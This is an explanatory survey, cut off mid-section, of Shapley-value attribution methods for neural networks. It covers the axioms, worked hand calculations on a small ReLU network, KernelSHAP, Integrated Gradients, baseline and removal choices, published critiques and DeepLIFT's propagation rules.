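# Layer-wise and model-level Shapley attribution in neural networks

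## Shapley values and the meanings of "layer-wise" and "model-level"

Shapley attribution divides a number that describes a neural network's behaviour, such as a predicted probability or an accuracy score, among the parts that contributed to it. Those parts may be input features (such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a patient's record), single units inside the network, or whole layers. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for this division in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share what they earn together.

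A neural network is a function built from simpler functions called layers. The first layer turns the input x, a list of numbers, into a new list. Each later layer transforms the list from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output f(x). The intermediate numbers are the activations of the hidden units. A typical hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

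Nonlinearity makes attribution hard. For a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the obvious credit for feature i is βᵢxᵢ, although Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that even this implicitly compares the feature's value with xᵢ = 0. In a deep network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single weight gives a feature's importance.

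### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a payoff function v. The players are whatever receives credit, and v assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of them, called a coalition, including the empty one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work that day. The problem is how to divide v(N), the profit when every employee comes to work, among them.

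Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, calculates a player's value by having the players arrive in random order, with all orders equally likely. The value is the expected rise in the payoff when that player joins those already present. Averaging over orders gives credit to players who can replace each other. For example, if two employees can do the same job and one is enough, profit doesn't fall when either one alone stays at home. Paying each employee only the profit lost in their absence would therefore give both nothing, even though the company needs the work.

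Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, computes Shapley values for a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each. A coalition with a majority has payoff 1, and any other has payoff 0. If the large party arrives first or second, the coalition still lacks a majority. If it arrives fifth or sixth, the small parties already have a majority without it. It turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. The small parties share the rest equally and get 2/15 each.

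Grouping the orders by who comes before player i gives the usual formula:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is a weight. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! put exactly the members of S before i, because those members can come in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The weight is therefore the probability that i finds precisely S on arrival. With three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single players and 1/3 for the pair. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of that size, which makes it easier to see that every coalition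 size counts equally.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values of all players sum to v(N) − v(∅), the payoff of everybody minus the payoff of nobody. Writers on explanation also call this completeness or local accuracy.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
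- **Linearity:** if a payoff function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.

Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero. A network still has an output when every feature is absent, and that output is rarely zero, so the efficiency axiom subtracts v(∅).

Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the short proof of uniqueness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It uses games whose payoff is 1 if all members of some group T are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players and receive zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/|T|. Every payoff function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines each player's share in every other game. The Shapley value thus splits each joint effect equally among the players who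 produce it.

Serrano regards additivity, the core of the linearity axiom, as the axiom with the weakest basis in fairness and as mainly a way to keep the mathematics simple. But H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity or the null-player axiom, by requiring instead that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), bases its uniqueness theorem on Young's result. All these theorems take the payoff function v as given, so they determine how to divide v(N) − v(∅) but not whether v is a sensible choice.

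### Three choices behind every method

A trained network is not a cooperative game, as Chen and colleagues stress, so someone has to construct v from it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises a feature's influence. For example, a permutation test summarises influence by removing one feature at a time, while SHAP uses the Shapley value. Methods that use the Shapley value all share the same summary, but their players need not be features, so defining such a method requires three choices: what the players are, what the payoff is, and how to simulate an absent player.

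The players are most often input features, but they don't have to be. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) treats the units of a trained network as players. *TopoSHAP* (2026), which concerns networks that process structures more general than graphs, defines two games on the same model. One gives credit to the cells of the input, and the other gives credit to the "neighborhoods" along which the architecture passes information.

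The payoff is commonly the network's output for one input, its loss (a measure of error) on one example, or its performance over a dataset. It can also be an array of numbers, in which case the formula applies to each entry separately. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* describes a network that generates 32 images of faces, where each unit's contribution is an array with the same shape as that set of images.

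An ordinary trained network requires a number in every input slot, so the values of absent features must be replaced. The simplest method takes the replacements from a baseline x′, a reference input, so that v(S) is the output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from x′. Other methods draw replacements from the data, either ignoring the features kept (marginal removal) or taking them into account (conditional removal). A hidden unit or layer can be removed by setting its activation to a fixed value, and a layer can also be skipped.

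Different choices can give different scores for the same prediction, even when every score is computed correctly. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2, because the product is 0 unless both features are 1. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1.

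### What "layer-wise" and "model-level" can mean

Researchers use "layer-wise" for three kinds of calculation that give credit to different things.

Propagated attribution assigns credit to the input features, and the layers only pass it along. The calculation divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and continues down to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an early method of this type, conserves the total from one layer to the next. Deep SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, passes back multipliers derived from the Shapley values of small components of the network. Wang and colleagues use the term "layer-wise explanations" for a forward computation, in which every layer of a specially built network computes Shapley values on the way to the prediction.

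"Layer-wise" can also refer to scores for the units of one hidden layer. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to a software library of attribution methods, uses "layer attribution" for the contribution of each neuron in a layer and "primary attribution" for that of each input feature. One example of layer attribution is conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines as the part of an input attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. The conductances of all units in any one layer sum to f(x) − f(x′). Conductance builds on Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and does not switch coalitions of units on and off. Sarpong and Commey identify Integrated Gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value, a continuous relative of the Shapley value.

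Finally, the players can be the layers, usually with task performance as the payoff, as in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) and *TACTICL* (2026). Each layer gets one number, its layer Shapley value, which contains no information about which input features mattered.

"Model-level" has two meanings. It can describe an explanation of one prediction that treats the network as a single function, as SHAP does in its general form. The result is a local attribution. The term can also describe a feature's global importance, which is its role over a whole dataset. *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration* gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack from medical examinations. If some variables turn out not to influence its predictions, the modeller can remove them. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020)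 likewise distinguishes payoff functions for an individual prediction from those for behaviour across the dataset. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) uses the dataset kind, dividing the model's reduction in expected loss among the input features.

| Term | Who receives credit | What the method divides | How it simulates absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise: propagated attribution | Input features | One prediction | Baseline values, with a rule for each layer |
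| Layer-wise: scores within a hidden layer | Hidden units | Usually one prediction | Switching units off; conductance instead moves the input gradually from the baseline |
| Layer-wise: layers as players | Whole layers | Usually performance on a task | Skipping or replacing the layer |
| Model-level: local attribution | Input features | One prediction | Baseline values or values from the data |
| Model-level: global importance | Input features | Performance over a dataset | Usually values from the data |

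Propagated attribution and model-level local attribution can share all three choices and differ only in how the scores are calculated. When they do, one can check the propagated scores against the exact Shapley values of the whole network. One cannot directly check a layer Shapley value against a feature's global importance, because they measure the contributions of different players.

### The example network

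A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to calculate everything by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ + h₂

The input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The players are the two features, the payoff is the output, and an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0. There are four coalitions:

| Features present | Input to the network | h₁ | h₂ | Payoff |
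|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | ReLU(−2) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | (2, 0) | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 | 2 |
| x₂ alone | (0, 1) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 |

Two features can join in two orders. If x₁ joins first, it raises the payoff from 0 to 2, and x₂ then leaves it at 2. If x₂ joins first, the payoff stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 2. The formula gives each order a weight of 1/2:

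φ₁ = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0

The exact Shapley values are (2, 0). They sum to 2, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0), as efficiency requires.

The zero for x₂ may look odd, since x₂ feeds both hidden units. When x₁ is present, adding x₂ raises h₁ from 0 to 1 and lowers h₂ from 2 to 1, and the two changes cancel in the output. Linearity makes the cancellation visible, because the output is a sum and each hidden unit can have its own game:

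- With h₁ as the payoff, the four coalitions earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. The unit is active only when both features are present, and they split the credit as (½, ½).
- With h₂ as the payoff, the coalitions earn 0, 2, 0 and 1. Feature x₁ adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, for an average of 1½. Feature x₂ adds 0 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, for an average of −½.

Adding the two pairs gives (2, 0) again. x₂ affects each unit inside the network, but for this input and baseline it has no effect on the output.

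The zero also does not mean that the network ignores x₂ in general. At the input (1, 1), with the same baseline, the payoffs are 0 for no features, 1 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 0 for both, so the Shapley values are (½, −½). Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the null player in the axiom, who adds nothing in a particular game, with a feature that the model's formula does not contain.

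### The cost of exact values

The exact calculation for two features uses only the four payoffs in the coalition table. Each additional player doubles the number of rows, because every existing coalition can be formed with or without the new player, so n players have 2ⁿ coalitions. Unless v has some special structure, no payoff can be derived from the others, and the exact calculation requires evaluating all 2ⁿ. Each v(S) has to be evaluated only once, because the same value is used in every player's formula.

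In *TopoSHAP*, the game over the architecture has 11 players and 2¹¹ = 2,048 coalitions, which is feasible. Twenty players make 1,048,576 coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey consider about the practical limit. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and the number of coalitions, 2⁷⁸⁴, has 237 digits. If the payoff is performance over a dataset, each coalition also requires a pass through the data, so 2,048 coalitions and 1,000 examples require about two million runs of the network. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows.

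Sampling can reduce the computation. *TopoSHAP* draws T random orders for its larger game, adds the players one at a time in each order, and averages their marginal contributions. The computation then grows with T times n instead of 2ⁿ. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is proportional to 1/T. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP instead uses the structure of the model, combining easily computed Shapley values for simple components into approximate values for the whole network.

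## Attributing one prediction to the inputs of the whole network

The most direct way to explain a prediction is to ignore the layers and treat the network as a single function f. The input features are the players, and the method only runs f on altered inputs and compares the outputs. Such methods are called model-agnostic because they work for any model one can run. Most of them estimate Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions. Integrated Gradients does not use coalitions, but it needs the network's gradients.

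### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling, which *TopoSHAP* uses for its larger game, works the same way for input features. It switches the features on one at a time in T random orders, runs the network after each step and averages the changes in output for each feature. The outputs with no features and with all features are the same in every order, so T orders of n features require T(n − 1) + 2 runs. An image of 784 pixels requires 783,002 runs for 1,000 orders. The changes in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly even when the individual scores are still inaccurate.

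Estimates from a small sample of input orders can be misleading. In the example network, the hidden unit h₁ has Shapley values (½, ½), but the order x₁, x₂ alone gives (0, 1), and the reverse order alone gives (1, 0). Antithetic sampling, which pairs each sampled order with its reverse, gives the exact values here from a single pair.

An older variant, IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation), draws separate orders for each feature. Chen and colleagues explain that this roughly doubles the number of runs because neighbouring features no longer share outputs. The scores also may not add up exactly. However, IME can use adaptive sampling, which assigns more runs to features whose marginal contributions vary a lot and few to features that hardly matter.

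### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together by linear regression. It approximates the payoff function by a sum with one term for each feature present:

u(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

It then chooses the φ's that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(S) [v(S) − u(S)]², with w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) |S| (n − |S|)],

where the sum runs over coalitions and C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the approximation must match both exactly. This fixes φ₀ = v(∅) and makes the scores satisfy efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the solution is the set of Shapley values. LIME, an earlier method, fits the same kind of linear approximation with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb, and its coefficients are generally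 not Shapley values.

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 15 features, a coalition of one or fourteen has weight 1/15, and a coalition of seven or eight has weight 1/25,740.

For example, the regression can be solved by hand for f = x₁x₂ + x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with baseline (0, 0, 0). The payoff is 0 for x₁ or x₂ alone, 1 for x₃ alone, 1 for each pair and 2 for all three. The six coalitions other than the empty and full ones each have weight 1/3. The scores must sum to 2, and x₁ and x₂ play the same role, so φ₁ = φ₂ = b and φ₃ = 2 − 2b for some b. The squared errors are then b², (1 − 2b)² and (1 − b)², each occurring twice. Their total is smallest at b = ½, which gives the scores (½, ½, 1). These are the Shapley values, even though the approximation is imperfect and predicts ½ for x₁ alone, where the true payoff is 0.

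If the regression includes every coalition, the computation time is of order 2ⁿ + n³, where the n³ term comes from solving the equations. In practice, KernelSHAP samples a moderate number of coalitions according to their weights and solves the regression for those.

Chen and colleagues compared the sampling methods on boosted trees, for which a specialised algorithm can compute the exact values. Antithetic KernelSHAP converged fastest on a diabetes dataset with 10 features and a health survey with 79. On a blog dataset with 280 features, methods with adaptive sampling did better. The researchers suspected that many of these features had almost no effect, so they added 100 useless features to the diabetes data. Convergence slowed, and it slowed least for the adaptive methods. The experiment did not include neural networks, but the result may matter for them because they often have far more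 than 280 inputs.

FastSHAP trains a second model in advance, using the KernelSHAP objective on many examples, to output the scores in one pass. Explanations are then quick to compute, but their accuracy depends on how well the second model has learned to predict the scores.

### Integrated Gradients

The sampling methods described so far switch each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated Gradients moves all features together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

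IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The derivative measures how quickly the output changes with feature i at a point on the line. The integral averages this derivative over the whole line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in the feature along the line. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. Each gradient calculation covers all features at once, so this method usually takes far less computation than sampling coalitions.

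*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) relates Integrated Gradients to the Shapley value. Each feature's change is divided into m small steps, and each step is treated as a separate player. When many small steps are taken in random order, all the features advance at nearly the same rate, so the route from baseline to input stays close to the straight line. If f is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps therefore approaches its Integrated Gradients score as m grows. This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value.

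On the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The quantity inside h₂ is α, which is positive all the way. The quantity inside h₁ is 3α − 2, which is positive only on the last third. The derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is therefore 1 on the first two thirds and 2 on the last third, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 and then 0. Multiplying the averages by the distances gives

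IG₁ = 2 × (⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2) = 2.67

IG₂ = 1 × (⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 0) = −0.67

The scores add up to 2, as efficiency requires, but they differ from the exact Shapley values of (2, 0). On the first two thirds of the line, h₁ is off, so raising x₂ only lowers h₂, which reduces x₂'s Integrated Gradients score. The Shapley calculation uses only the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Integrated Gradients does not use the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 1), because those points are not on the line.

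Neither result is a miscalculation. Sundararajan and Najmi prove, under minor technical conditions, that each method is the only one to satisfy a certain list of axioms, and the two lists differ in a single entry:

- **Demand monotonicity** belongs to the baseline Shapley value. If the output never falls when a feature rises, then giving that feature a higher value must not lower its score.
- **Proportionality** belongs to Integrated Gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

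Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs, whereas the Shapley values are 170 and 46. They find the proportional result somewhat more principled. They also note that, for images with a black baseline, the inputs along the straight line used by Integrated Gradients are darker copies of the picture, whereas a Shapley coalition mixes original pixels with black ones and looks less like a real image.

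### Marginal and conditional removal

The calculations above use a single baseline. Let x_S be the values of the features in S, and let R be the remaining features. The three common payoff functions are then:

- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)
- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where X_R comes from the data without regard to x_S
- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], where X_R comes only from cases that match x_S

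In practice, marginal removal fills in the absent features from each example in a set and averages the network's outputs. By linearity, the resulting scores are the average of the Shapley values computed with each example as the only baseline. With 100 examples, each coalition requires 100 runs of the network.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, then simplified it under two assumptions. If the features are independent, conditional removal becomes marginal removal. If the model is also linear, a single baseline made of the features' averages is enough, and the score of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

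The second shortcut fails for the example network. Suppose the data consist of two examples, (0, 0) and (2, 2). At the input (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives Shapley values of (2, 0). The baseline (2, 2) gives (0, 0), because the output is then 2 for every coalition. Marginal removal averages these results to get (1, 0), but using the average of the two examples, (1, 1), as the only baseline gives (2, 0).

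The difference between marginal and conditional removal is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f = x₁, let the second input always be an exact copy of the first, and let their average be 0. For the input (1, 1), the payoffs are:

| Features present | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

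The rows differ only where x₂ is the only input kept. Marginal removal fills in x₁ with random values from the data, so the average output is 0. Conditional removal uses only examples in which x₂ = 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1. The Shapley values are (1, 0) under marginal removal and (½, ½) under conditional removal.

Conditional removal can thus give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not take body mass index as an input. Body mass index still appears important under conditional removal because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which do influence the prediction. This may be what an auditor needs when checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through substitutes, but it is misleading for someone debugging the model.

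Conditional removal is also much harder to compute. If someone's height is 5.879 feet, few other people in the data will match it exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case where no other example shares any of the input's values. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the example itself, so the first feature in each order receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. They found that conditional scores for a linear diabetes model gave credit to seven of ten features that the model did not use. One can accept near matches instead, but then the scores depend on how near a match has to be.

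Other approaches train an additional model, either a generative model that produces plausible values for the absent features or a surrogate that predicts the network's average output from any subset of features. Chen and colleagues consider these two the most promising options, but note that the accuracy of both is hard to check because the true conditional averages are rarely known.

### Experiments with different baselines

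When the baseline is a single point, recoding a feature can change its attribution without changing any prediction. Chen and colleagues consider a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline and men coded as 0, a man's gender receives a score of 0. If men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are adjusted to keep the predictions the same, the score becomes −10.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, tested the effect on a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 75.56% accuracy. They compared two baselines, a single all-black image and a set of 1,000 random training images. With the black image, dark pixels received very little credit, even where they formed a visible part of the object, because replacing a black baseline pixel with a black pixel from the photograph changes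 nothing. With the 1,000 images, dark pixels received a large share. The researchers computed these scores with their own fast approximation, which passes credit back through the layers, but they found the same bias with IME and Integrated Gradients, so the cause is the baseline and not the approximation.

Their other experiment used a network trained on a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within 15 years. When a 74-year-old man was compared with the whole survey population, age and gender were among the most important features. When he was compared only with other older men, gender had no effect, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Both rankings explain the same prediction, the first relative to the average person and the second relative to his peers.

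The researchers clustered the survey population by age and gender to choose such groups systematically. They tested the scores for older men by replacing features, in order of importance, with their averages among older men. Scores based on the matching group predicted the effect of these replacements much better than scores based on everyone. Because the test also used older men as its reference, it confirms that the scores work for comparing a man with his peers, but not that this comparison is better than comparing him with the whole population.

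In text, a replacement word can carry its own meaning. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a version of the language model BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a probability of 0.0347 of being negative. When the sampling procedure removed "plot" by replacing it with "practice", that probability rose to 0.5147. For that coalition and replacement, "plot" therefore appears to push the prediction strongly towards positive, although the change came from "practice".

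Lu's remedy gives more weight to replacement words that, on their own, leave the model unsure of the label. It improved the results for BERT on all five datasets in tests that hide words in order of their scores. Its effect on agreement with human rankings was less consistent. The rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.229 for random replacements on film reviews, but fell from 0.165 to 0.095 for conditional replacements on SNIPS, a set of requests to a voice assistant. One researcher supplied the human rankings, so these figures are weak evidence in either direction. The weighting applies only to the output without the feature, so the scores no longer divide up a single payoff function and need not satisfy efficiency.

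How a dataset encodes its features has a similar effect. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied boosted trees that predict whether a person in Virginia earns more than $50,000. In one case, they kept the model fixed and grouped age into 12 ranges for the explanation, representing each range by its median age. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. When they also retrained the model on grouped ages, age's rank shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. Part of that shift could be accurate, because the retrained models may really use age differently. The fixed-model case is stronger evidence that encoding affects the explanation, because only the description of the data changed.

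Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *VARSHAP* against filling in absent features with values from the whole dataset. A local attribution should describe how the model behaves near the input, they argue, but distant replacement values make it depend on behaviour far away. Their method instead adds small random changes to the absent features and uses the variance of the output as the value function. A feature is important if fixing its value makes the output vary less.

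In the example network, both hidden units are active close to (2, 1), and the output there is exactly 2x₁ − 2. Small changes to x₂ have no effect, so VARSHAP would give x₂ a score of zero, whereas Integrated Gradients gives it −0.67. But variance does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. The scores also no longer explain why the prediction differs from a baseline, which is often what people want to know.

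### An application to video-language models

In a large transformer (the type of network behind current language models), treating each pixel or word fragment as a player would create far too many players. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) therefore treated each video frame and each word as one player. They studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, using the model's raw score for the correct answer as the payoff. They replaced absent frames with blank ones and absent words with spaces, which amounts to using a single baseline, and sampled 5,000 coalitions for each question.

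One of the models, VideoLLaMA3, contains a language model with about seven billion parameters and received up to 180 frames per video. Pollard and Wray tested it on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. They took the absolute values of the scores and compared the video, the question and the answer options in two ways. They also measured how accuracy changed when they blanked out each part completely:

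| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share when comparing the average frame or word | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy without this part (0.70 with everything) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models make too little use of video. The average frame does contribute much less than the average word, but frames from the same video often resemble each other, and the Shapley value divides credit among players that can replace one another. A frame's low score is therefore partly a result of the number of frames. The totals, which match the accuracy figures better, show that the video matters more than the question and that the answer options matter most. The model still chooses the correct answer 64% of the time without seeing the question, which suggests that it often picks the option that fits the video.

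The shares also depend on the task. When the researchers added more wrong answers to choose from, the answer options contributed less, and the video and the question contributed more.

### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are not a suitable general measure of feature importance, partly because both ways of drawing replacements from the data have serious faults.

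With conditional removal, the scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features A and B, both with an average of 0, and both equal 1 in the input. Neither has any effect without the other, so each receives ½. If we add a third feature C that always equals B, A contributes whenever it is added after at least one of B and C. This happens in two thirds of all orders, so A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C receive 1/6 each. The predictions have not changed, but A now appears four times as important as B. Two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results only because one of them listed a redundant feature.

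Marginal removal creates impossible inputs. If a dataset contains X₁, X₂ and their product X₃, replacing X₃ alone almost always breaks the relationship between them. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs on them affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but look fair in KernelSHAP's explanations because they behave differently on the artificial inputs it produces.

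Their remaining objections apply even when all features are independent. If a model multiplies d such features, each with an average of 0, the payoff is 0 until the last feature is added. Every feature therefore receives the same score, f(x)/d, even if one has a value of 100 and another 0.01. A high score is also not a guide to action. For f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x following a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, so x receives a score of 2. The output is already at its maximum, so raising x further would lower it, even though the high score might encourage the person to do so.

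They also cite user studies. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP plots showed but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

Chen, Covert and colleagues give the best reply to the first part of this critique. They note that correlated features also cause difficulty in ordinary linear regression, where the coefficients can be split between two strongly correlated variables in many ways that predict equally well. In their view, marginal removal describes which inputs the function uses, while conditional removal describes which inputs carry information about its output. In the example with f = x₁ and a copied feature, (1, 0) is the correct attribution for the first purpose and (½, ½) for the second.

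This reply justifies having two kinds of score, but it does not make either a general measure of importance. It also does not solve the problem of artificial inputs. Chen and his co-authors accept that marginal removal uses unrealistic data, but consider it worthwhile for finding out what the model depends on. The reply does not address the product example either. The features in that example receive equal scores, which correctly reflects that none has any effect without the others, but a single number per feature cannot also show how sensitive the output is to each.

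To make Shapley values more useful for guiding action, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the purpose. If a bank has refused someone a loan, the baseline can share the applicant's age and differ only in things the applicant could change. Kumar and colleagues reply that even with a well-chosen baseline, a Shapley value does not give the effect of an action, because it averages over many partial changes. In the example network, at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 and x₂ has a Shapley value of −½, but setting x₂ back to 0 raises the output by 1 rather than ½. Running the network once on the changed input is enough to find the effect of a particular change.

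## Passing attribution backwards through the layers

Sampling methods may run a network hundreds of thousands of times to explain one image. But each layer is a simple function, and dividing credit within a single unit is easy. Propagated attribution therefore passes credit back from the output one layer at a time, in a single backward pass much like computing a gradient. The resulting scores usually only approximate the Shapley values of the whole network.

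### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures). DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records the difference Δ between each unit's two activations. It then divides each unit's difference among the units that feed it so that their contributions add up to that difference, which applies the efficiency axiom to one unit at a time.

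The multiplier from a to b is the contribution of a to Δb, divided by Δa. It resembles a derivative, but describes the whole change from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers combine by a chain rule:

m(xᵢ → f) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → hⱼ) × m(hⱼ → f),

where the sum runs over the hidden units. The score of xᵢ is its multiplier times Δxᵢ.

Using differences from a baseline avoids a problem that gradients have with saturated outputs. If the output is the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1, and both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero because small changes have no effect. Removing either input alone also changes nothing. But the output is 1 higher than at the baseline (0, 0), and DeepLIFT gives each input ½, which is also its Shapley value.

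A typical unit computes a weighted sum z and then applies a nonlinear function y = g(z). The weighted sum is easy to divide among the inputs. An input a with weight w contributes wΔa to Δz, and the bias (the added constant) cancels because it is the same in both runs. For the nonlinear part, Shrikumar and colleagues propose two rules.

The **Rescale** rule uses the multiplier Δy/Δz. In the example network, the sum inside h₁ rises from −2 to 1, with 2 of the increase coming from x₁ and 1 from x₂. The unit's output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3 and the contributions are 0.67 and 0.33. The sum inside h₂ and the unit's output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the contributions are 2 and −1. Adding the contributions from both units gives 2.67 for x₁ and −0.67 for x₂.

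Integrated Gradients gave the same scores. Along the straight line from baseline to input, z changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average derivative is Δy/Δz. The two methods therefore agree for any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, but they can differ in deeper networks.

The **RevealCancel** rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let z′ be the baseline value of z, and let Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ be the totals of the positive and negative contributions. The rule averages the effect of each total over the two orders in which they can arrive:

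Δy⁺ = ½ [g(z′ + Δz⁺) − g(z′)] + ½ [g(z) − g(z′ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [g(z′ + Δz⁻) − g(z′)] + ½ [g(z) − g(z′ + Δz⁺)]

It then divides Δy⁺ among the positive inputs, and Δy⁻ among the negative ones, in proportion to their contributions to z.

In h₂, this gives 1½ to x₁ and −½ to x₂, the same as the exact calculation. Both contributions to h₁ are positive, so its scores stay the same as under Rescale.

| Rule within each unit | Scores from h₁ | Scores from h₂ | Total |
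|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | (0.67, 0.33) | (2, −1) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| RevealCancel | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2.17, −0.17) |
| Exact Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, 0) |

### The rules as approximate Shapley values

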